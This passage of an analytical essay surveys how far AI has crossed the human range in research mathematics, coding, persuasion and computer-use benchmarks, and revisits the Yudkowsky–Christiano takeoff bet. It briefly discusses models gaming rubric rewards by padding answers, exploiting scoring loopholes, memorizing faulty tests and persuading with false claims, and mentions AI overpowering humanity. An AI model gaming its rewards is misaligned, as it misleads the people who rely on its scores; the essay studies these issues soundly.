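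Lean cannot check whether a formal proof matches the one in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares the two. The Lean version often assumes stronger bounds on the derivatives of functions than the written one, so it does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

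Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on the same problem and alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied. If they are right, people contributed more to the proof than the announcement suggested. On 20 November the two published a stronger result, in which a fluid breaks down with no outside force acting on it. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

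OpenAI published far more mathematics on 6 October, in 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average computation per result was about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, much less than the process with 10,000 agents used. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result.

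OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. But the model tried about 4,000 problems, so the claimed full solutions cover only about 6% of those it tried. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the results. Most of the rest are general proofs, so the model did more than search for exceptions to conjectures.

Mathematicians have checked only some of this work. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also repaired 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half the results were released without full verification.

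In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of those without a Lean proof will contain errors, possibly serious ones. This is probably the best estimate available. Even when a result has a Lean proof, someone must confirm that the proof's opening statement matches the original problem, and Leech and colleagues found that nobody had done this for the release as of 10 October.

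A paper can be bad even if its proof is correct. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Another mathematician could not follow the paper about one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, was more positive, finding that the papers he read cited other people's work better. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays an interview with the number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose work became simpler once OpenAI claimed to have proved a special case of the Hodge conjecture. He was not sure anybody understood the proof.

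Research also involves choosing good questions, and it is unclear who chose these. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had come up with the questions itself, but OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, this is some evidence of a research skill that contests never test. OpenAI could provide better evidence by publishing the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, as Sutherland has asked.

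### The Riemann hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory

One of the October manuscripts made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. Its zeros, the points where it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from some well-understood cases, all the zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the real part is always exactly 1/2. The manuscript's proof rules out zeros with real parts above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8, which together make up a quarter of the strip. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out only thin regions near the strip's edges, which narrow as the imaginary part grows.

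On 20 November, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics that experts had already vetted. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. The evidence for this proof is much stronger than the evidence for most of the October manuscripts.

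The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). This is not a reason to doubt the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

It is harder to say how much credit the AI deserves. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied key steps, some of which he does not yet fully understand. Someone with less knowledge might have got nothing useful from the same model. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures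 that people built.

A person may also have solved the problem without any AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft proof with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's release. A colleague announced the draft hours after the release, and mathematicians were still working through its 900 pages. If it is correct, the best human and the best human–AI team reached the same result at nearly the same time. Few people expected an AI-assisted proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for one, and a group of experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay problems by the end of 2026.

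OpenAI's claim about a third Clay problem shows that the wording of a result also needs checking. In October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a strict mathematical sense. Five outside physicists confirmed in November that the Lean version corresponds to the problem, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the result a "very important milestone" in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof builds on Tadeusz Balaban's techniques from the 1980s, and Witten thought that ten people like Balaban would have solved the problem by the 1990s.

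Columbia mathematician Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement explicitly excludes this type of existence proof unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. He says OpenAI has not established them. Witten's praise and Woit's objection are compatible, because the theorem can be correct and important without solving the part of the prize problem that OpenAI said it had solved.

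### Software benchmarks

In 2025 OpenAI tested whether the training that raised its models' Codeforces ratings also helped with practical programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports results on 65 projects from HackerRank, a company that tests programmers. Each project requires a feature or an application built from several files, and the model does not see any tests. On the first attempt, o1 completed 63.9% of the projects, compared with about 51% for GPT-4o. o1 had beaten GPT-4o by far more on Codeforces, though the two scales are too different for an exact comparison. The training still helped with projects that were less like contest problems.

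The gains were larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from public software projects. A model is given the project's code and a description of the issue and writes a change, which automatic tests then check. o1-preview scored 8.1 points above GPT-4o, o1 scored 8.6 points above o1-preview, and an early version of o3 scored 22.8 points above o1. The total gain was 39.5 points, although each model had up to five tries at producing a usable change.

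Later work made these gains harder to interpret. OpenAI had built the Verified set by having people remove tasks with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. In February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 tasks that models most often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the whole set) still had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

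Bad tests lower every model's score, while memorization raises some models' scores, especially those of newer models with more recent training data. A gain of nearly 40 points is probably too large to come mostly from memorization, but its exact size means little. The highest scores might even show that a model has memorized what faulty tests expect.

### How long a task can be

METR measures software skill by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and gave only a lower bound of 16 hours. A correction in 2026 reduced some of the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. These tasks are much longer than most contest problems, so the models' gains extend to longer work.

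METR cannot say much about progress beyond that point, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To measure longer horizons, it would need tasks that take skilled people several days, and it would need to time people doing them. That is slow and expensive, and models are improving quickly in the meantime.

A 16-hour horizon is also less impressive than it sounds, because employers usually want a worker who succeeds more than half the time. By METR's standard fit, a model with that horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about three hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. The four-minute figure depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, but the tasks that people can safely leave to such a model without checking its work are still much shorter than 16 hours.

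### What programmers produce with AI

If AI could do most of a programmer's work, companies should be producing much more software. Some measures of output have risen a lot. A July 2026 study found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that another programmer usually reviews before they are added, had doubled with AI.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

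One possible explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. If it takes 36% of the time behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast but doesn't help with deciding what to build, reviewing changes or fixing problems, the total time falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77% of what it was. That allows 1.3 times as many releases. Another explanation is that much of the additional code is not worth releasing. The two percentages are consistent with both explanations, and they may not describe the same programmers.

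These studies measure how much people produce with AI, so they are weak evidence about where AI itself stands in the human range. An AI that wrote better code than any person could have little effect on releases if all the code still had to wait for the same reviewer. But the studies are good evidence that AI's crossing of the human range in programming contests did not quickly produce a similar change in finished software.

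Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI on work that combines programming with research. In two case studies, they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind machine-learning papers. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the results and rejected both.

This fits the gap between coding activity and releases, since the agents could write and run the software but did not turn it into research that experts would accept. But two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. The models have also improved since July. The test is worth repeating with more papers and with judges who don't know whether a person or a machine did the work.

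### Where AI has crossed the human range

In research mathematics, the best AI systems have probably crossed the human range for problems with an exact statement and a proof that a computer can check. They have nearly saturated Tier 4 and produced proofs that the best mathematicians had failed to find for decades. OpenAI's model has since solved far more open problems than any person could in the same time. The main doubt is how much human guidance the systems had, especially in Alpöge's work, and it will be hard to resolve while companies release so few details.

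Models went from solving 5% of Tier 4 problems to producing a proof about Navier–Stokes in 14 months. Those months cover only the top of the human range, because a model that solved two or three Tier 4 problems in 2025 was already better at such problems than nearly everyone who has studied mathematics.

AI is still moving through the human range in whole research projects and in software tasks that take more than a day. It succeeds at some of them, but people cannot predict which, and the failures can cost far more than the successes. Experts also have to spend time checking whether an attempt succeeded, which can cancel much of the benefit of a cheap attempt for a company or university.

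Nobody has a scale for clear explanation, maintainable code or good choice of question that would show when models cross the human range. To build one, experienced programmers could maintain a mixture of code from people and models for a year, without knowing who wrote which parts, and record how much of each part they had to rewrite. Mathematicians could do something similar with proofs, recording how many of the ideas they later use in their own work.

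## Tasks outside mathematics and code

In most fields, no computer can check whether work is good. The evidence so far supports part of the common view that AI crossed the human range quickly in contests only because automatic checks supplied the reward, and will therefore cross it slowly almost everywhere else. That view leaves out a second condition that matters about as much as checking.

### Checks and practice tasks

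Contest problems are easy to check, and there are many thousands of them to practise on. Other kinds of work may have only one of these advantages. Anyone can think of a thousand subjects for short stories in a few days, but no program can check which of the resulting stories are good. A program can check whether an expense claim was paid in the right amount to the right account, but somebody first has to build a realistic simulated office, with receipts, emails and bank records that agree with one another.

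| Task | Is success cheap to check? | Can people make practice tasks in bulk? |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics and programming | Yes | Yes |
| Unfamiliar computer games | Yes | Yes, with some design work |
| Forecasting | Yes, but only after the event | Past questions are plentiful, but models may have read the outcomes |
| Long office tasks on a computer | Mostly | No |
| Medical advice | Only with an expert's answer or checklist | Yes |
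| Persuasion | No, since someone has to ask the listeners | Only with people to persuade, or models standing in for them |
| Fiction | No | Yes |

These are rough judgements, and new methods can change them. A company can also pay for expensive checks or practice tasks if the work is valuable enough.

### Whether mathematical training helps elsewhere

If training in mathematics also improved other abilities, an effect called transfer, other fields would need fewer checks and practice tasks of their own. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models for transfer and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had improved little elsewhere. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred better than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions.

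The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained models from Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions in two ways. Some learned to imitate correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, and others learned by GRPO, with a reward only for the right answer. The imitation column shows results for the version trained on Qwen3-32B's full chains of thought.

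| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 AIME | 9.3% | 37.0% | 38.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

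Both methods worked about equally well on the AIME, but imitation made the model worse at programming and at following instructions. Reinforcement learning did not make it worse on any of these tests. After imitation, the model scored 1.7% on conversational questions, probably because it had stopped answering in the expected form, so some of the damage may be superficial. The drop in instruction-following is harder to explain this way.

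Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. They report 79.6% for reinforcement learning across the four tests of science, programming, planning and medicine, which would mean most of the gain carries over. But nearly all of this comes from the planning test. The base model scored only 10.7% on that test, and both kinds of training raised the score so much that the base model was probably failing to answer in the right format.

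Excluding the planning test, the relative gains were 35% in science, 37% in programming and 7% in medicine, an average of 26%. The average relative gain in mathematics was 176%, so only about 15% of it carried over to the other subjects. This figure may be too low, because the low starting scores on the AIME inflate the relative gain in mathematics. The model gained an average of 26 percentage points in mathematics and 9.5 percentage points on the other three tests.

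Some of the improvement transferred to other subjects, but the gains were much smaller than in mathematics and came mostly in science and programming, which resemble mathematics. OpenAI's o1 and o3 similarly improved on practical software tasks as well as on contests. The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on one set of questions, so it can't show how much transfer occurs in the largest models, but it gives little reason to expect mathematics training alone to produce a great novelist or doctor.

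### Rewarding answers with a checklist

Researchers have therefore tried to supply a reward directly in fields without exact answers. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had one model write a checklist, or rubric, for each question, and a second model grade answers against it. The reward is

r = Σ_j w_j c_j / Σ_j w_j

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Criteria about pitfalls have a weight of 0.9, and an answer meets them by avoiding the mistake.

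Suppose a woman writes that her father takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has just started taking ibuprofen for his back. A short rubric might grade two answers like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to ask a doctor or pharmacist before the next dose of ibuprofen (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | No |
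| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care (important) | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests asking about another painkiller (optional) | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids telling him to stop warfarin on his own (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The weights add up to 3.9. Answer A earns 2.9/3.9, or 0.74, and answer B earns 2.0/3.9, or 0.51. Training then makes answers like A more likely, as it does with correct answers in mathematics. An exact answer check is a rubric with a single criterion. With a longer rubric, answers to the same question rarely all get the same score, so even when the model answers a hard question badly every time, training can favor the least bad answer.

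Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Each question had a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, which GPT-4o-mini used to grade the answers. They got the best results when the grader read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up fixed weights. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, this method had a relative gain of up to 31% over training with a 1-to-10 score and no rubric. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test, the relative gain was up to 7%.

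The gain on GPQA is smaller than the gain on HealthBench but more trustworthy, because GPQA is multiple-choice and doesn't need a grader model. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that this particular grader scores highly.

Another experiment on 1,000 HealthBench questions separated the effect of the rubric from that of a reference answer (a good answer from an expert or a stronger model).

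| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Score from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric or a reference answer alone raised the score by about eight points, and the two together raised it by twelve. So models can write rubrics about as useful as people's, but they write better ones when somebody has already answered the question well. There may be nobody who can supply that answer for a question at the edge of human expertise. Rubric-based rewards could therefore be weakest near the top of the human range, where exact checks in mathematics work as well as they do on easier problems.

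The method has since spread. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards for exact questions with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone. Researchers have also used rubrics to penalise bad steps in mathematical solutions that reach the right answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites work on mixed rewards for creative writing and on rubrics that develop along with the model.

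Rubrics are easier to game than answer checks. The simplest way is to add a sentence for every criterion that a rubric might contain, whether or not it helps the person asking. Answer B could gain a full point by adding "ask your doctor" and still give dangerous advice about warfarin. A criterion that penalises padding would help, but somebody has to think of it in advance. Even a check by ordinary software can miss something obvious. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a check that covers only the places along the route would accept a driving route.

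Grading models do not reliably detect bad work that looks good. In the 2026 IMO, they gave too much credit on the hardest problems, and rubrics for medicine or law are much less exact than a marking scheme for a proof.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is a good test of whether fast progress needs automatic checks, because only the people being persuaded can show whether it worked. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and other institutions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

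The human persuaders ranged from random survey workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place.

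| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best survey workers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 12.9 points |

In the first two experiments, no individual persuader was reliably more persuasive than the AI systems. In another experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children asked participants to donate from a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person relative to the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

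The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one, and groups that made more claims changed more minds. The experiment therefore shows that AI is better than experts at persuading people by text, but not that it chooses better arguments. Canvassers used to talking face to face might do much better in person.

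When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor humans had a detectable effect on donations after four and a half months.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI can surpass the best humans only on tasks where answers can be checked automatically. Hackenburg and colleagues cite early studies in which AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average and could not match professional debaters. The experiments don't show how much reasoning training contributed, particularly because they included a version of GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. Years of training on human preferences may have made the models more persuasive, because people tend to reward answers that convince them.

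Persuasion also shows what could go wrong if companies used human reactions as the training reward. Participants were almost no more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Training a model to change minds would reward it for making more claims, and these participants' reactions would have done almost nothing to discourage false ones.

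### Games and forecasts

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports that people can solve every game. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which gives the fair comparison. It scored 99.9% the same day with other software that used OpenAI's own features for handling long sessions.

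The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% was very fast, but it is consistent with the view that quick progress needs automatic checks, because a computer can score the games and companies can design similar ones for training. The foundation keeps the games behind these scores private, so the model could not have just memorized them, but outsiders don't know how much it had practised on similar games. The rise also doesn't show how long a model takes to cross the human range, because 0.5% does not correspond to any human level and 62.7% is still below what people achieve together.

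An AI system has won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, forecasting tournaments in which entrants estimate the probabilities of real events. Forecasts are easy to score, but only after the events have happened, and by then a newer model's training data may include the outcomes. As in programming contests, a single win is weak evidence that a system is usually better than the best people, especially because an entrant with slightly wrong probabilities can finish first if a few related questions happen to resolve in its favor.

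### Long tasks on a computer

*OSWorld 2.0*, unlike fiction, has tasks that are hard to make but results that are easy to check. It contains 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an AI agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, emails, bank records and an old report, and a new email may arrive during the task and change what it should do. Programs decide about 88% of the score, and models grade the rest.

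Trained people designed and built about 90% of the tasks one at a time for XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark. Interviews with professionals also produced good tasks but cost too much to do often. Tasks proposed by a language model were quick to produce, but they combined unrelated steps, used unrealistic documents and often had loopholes in their scoring. Training on thousands of such tasks might mostly teach a model to exploit loopholes.

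Epoch AI distinguishes full completion, where a model passes every checkpoint in a task, from the partial score, the average share of checkpoints passed. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best results, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. It scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where the median task takes about two minutes.

The full-completion rate exaggerates small differences in reliability. Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. If a model passed each one independently 94% of the time, it would complete 19% of the tasks, but at 97% it would complete 44%. Real checkpoints are not independent, because one wrong assumption can make a model fail many of them, but the example shows why the completion rate can more than double without a dramatic change in ability.

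Scores have risen since June, but it is unclear by how much. Snorkel AI, which helped with the benchmark, lists full-completion rates of both 44.33% and 31.43% for Claude Opus 5 at the same setting on its *Computer Use* leaderboard, without explaining the difference. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, identifies the lower figure as Snorkel AI's own run and warns that a new release in August changed both tasks and grading. The 72.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it is not comparable with either figure.

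Even the lower figure is a 50% increase in a few months, so progress has not been slow. But the benchmark's builders completed the tasks themselves to check that they were possible, so AI is still well below a competent person. In June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also did worse on longer tasks, completing 20% to 24% of those that take a person less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes.

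The models failed mostly because they forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user, rather than because of trouble with clicking or coding. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Contest problems require much less tracking of requirements, checking for messages, and asking questions, because the full statement is given at the start and does not change.

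The failures are also expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt, or roughly $350 per completed task. Simular, a company that helped build the benchmark, reports a full completion rate of 28.25% at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task.

Other tests of office work give uneven results. Snorkel AI lists a best pass rate of 46.0% for a set of legal tasks but only 15.8% for building financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra got that 15.8% in OpenAI's coding software and half that in ChatGPT, so the tools may account for part of the difficulty. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its November model passed more than twice as many legal assignments as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. None of these figures comes with scores for weak and strong human professionals, so they can show that models have improved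 but not that they have crossed the human range.

Writing for human readers is harder still to score. OpenAI describes the new model's prose as having less filler, but a company's opinion of its own product is poor evidence. A better test would have readers compare texts by models and good writers without knowing who wrote which. For fiction, this would measure much of what matters. For a medical leaflet or a legal memo, experts would also have to check the facts, since the persuasion experiments suggest that ordinary readers can accept false claims as readily as true ones.

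### Whether models generalise worse than people

Some researchers think this unevenness has a deeper cause than a lack of checks or practice tasks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a fundamental problem. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a fuller case in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. People who are good at one task are usually good at similar ones, but models can solve very hard problems and then fail at easy ones that look much the same.

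One of Mitchell's examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is still 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but a solver who thinks size matters might subtract five. All the models they tested did substantially worse when such details were added. Mitchell also points out that GPT-4 did much better on programming problems published before its training ended than on later ones, which suggests that it had memorized some answers.

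This evidence is about older models, and memorization can't explain wins in live contests with new problems. The Apple result would also be stronger evidence with a human comparison, because irrelevant details mislead people too. But the newer evidence still fits the argument. The training in Huan and colleagues' experiment helped far more in mathematics than elsewhere, and Claude Opus 4.8 did well on two-minute computer tasks but failed most of the longer ones. A model needs thousands of practice problems to become good at olympiad mathematics, probably far more than a gifted teenager does.

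Even if AI generalises poorly, it could still cross the human range quickly, because companies can build a separate training set for each valuable field, as they have done for mathematics and programming. Progress in a field would then depend on how quickly people could build realistic tasks and reliable ways of scoring them. On this account, computer use should improve quickly once companies have learned to produce office tasks in bulk, while fields in which experts disagree about what counts as good work should take longer.

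Experiments that control what a model practises would give better evidence against Sutskever and Mitchell. A company could leave a field out of reinforcement learning and test whether the model still improved there about as much as in the fields it had practised. Researchers could also give people and a model the same small number of new games to learn from, then test both on changed versions of those games. If the model needed no more practice than the people and lost no more of its skill when the rules changed, the claim that models generalise worse than people would be hard to defend. Companies could make results like those on ARC-AGI-3 much more informative by publishing which games their models had trained on.

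## What the crossing does for the narrow-range claim

In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that Yudkowsky's chart, which puts the village idiot almost next to Einstein, was "completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied that he had "underestimated this distance", at least partly out of youthful idealism. But he added that the stretch had taken less than 7% of AI's 75 years, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1.

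These qualifications don't fit together well. If AI entered the human range five years earlier, it had spent far longer there than the weeks or months Yudkowsky once had in mind. If it entered with GPT-4o, in May 2024, it had been there for little more than a year, which is too short to show that the range is wide, so he had hardly anything to concede yet.

The 7% is also a share of years rather than effort, and spending on AI has grown enormously. If spending had doubled every two years throughout, the last five years would account for 82% of the total, and by that measure the human range would make up most of the distance AI has covered.

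Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, responded on LessWrong that he had long thought of the chart as the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about AI, and that as far as he knew they had never publicly addressed it. Adam Scholl asked what evidence he meant, since Scholl took the essay to be about how large differences in intelligence could be in principle. Shlegeris then called his own comment sloppy and said he agreed with the essay.

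Yudkowsky told him there was no need to take anything back. Yudkowsky had meant that he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", not about the space above Einstein. So he gave up the quick-crossing reading and kept the headroom reading. That seems to settle what he meant in 2025, though several people in the discussion had always read the chart as showing headroom and could not see what he was conceding.

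The concession matters beyond the chart. A commenter who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had understood him to mean that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The commenter thought many of the institute's other predictions made sense only if this was true.

### The olympiad bet

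Yudkowsky also pointed out that his peers had rarely offered a clear bet against him, and that he had won the one they did offer. That bet was with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress. They discussed it in November 2021, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) set out the terms. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, for at least one IMO from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would win gold under its time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

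They staked reputation rather than money. Christiano measured the stakes in bits, using the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two men gave to whatever happened:

gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits to Christiano

One bit means that someone who had trusted both men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano thought a much smaller adjustment would also be reasonable, because neither man had thought about the question carefully.

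Christiano said in early 2025 that he would judge by that year's olympiad alone. He said this on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold market where people bet play money on the outcome. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold cutoff that July. According to a comment on his original post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it.

He had written down in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of a hard takeoff, in which AI rises very rapidly to far above human ability, would go from 30% to about 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 would go from 25% to about 40%. A gold medal would suggest to him that engineering effort and social facts, rather than slow, smooth gains from scaling, limit the speed of a takeoff.

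The numbers imply that he saw gold as moderate evidence for a hard takeoff. If he gave gold an 8% chance overall, and a win would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, he must have given gold about a 13% chance if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if not. Failure to win gold would have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff only to about 28%.

Christiano also planned a smaller update if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. He separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the "hardest problem" of any of the four olympiads under the same conditions. To avoid arguments later, he defined the hardest problem as problem 6. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

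The rule made a difference in 2024. AlphaProof solved problem 6, a functional equation and therefore algebra, and a trader on Manifold thought it had arguably got lucky. But DeepMind's systems failed the two combinatorics problems, including problem 3, so by the rule they had not solved the hardest problem. In 2025 problem 6 was the tiling problem, which is combinatorics, so it counted, and neither company's system solved it.

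The 4% event therefore seems not to have happened, and the smaller update applies. Several systems wrote correct proofs of all six problems in 2026, only a year after the deadline.

The 2025 paper was also lucky for machines. Christiano had expected most of a machine's chance of gold to come from getting one easy paper in four tries. In a reply to his post, a former IMO silver medallist warned that on a paper like 2015's, a program built for certain types of problem might score 35 points without coming close to solving problem 6. The 2025 scores fit that pattern, but the winning systems were general language models rather than specialised solvers. The perfect scores a year later also make luck a poor explanation for the trend.

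Even a clear win is weak evidence about how wide the human range is. The bet was about the date of one event, but measuring a crossing time requires two dates. Yudkowsky would still have won if AI had taken thirty years to climb from weak contestant to gold, as long as it got there by 2025. He had also thought gold by 2025 unlikely, giving it a 16% chance. Another commenter thought most people working in deep learning would have given a higher number, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy about the bet.

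Christiano warned that the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in, and that it didn't bear much on deep facts about intelligence. It also couldn't test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had worked on theorem proving before. His warning seems right, and it also applies to anyone who cites the medal as proof that Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence was correct.

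### Whether the speed revives the claim

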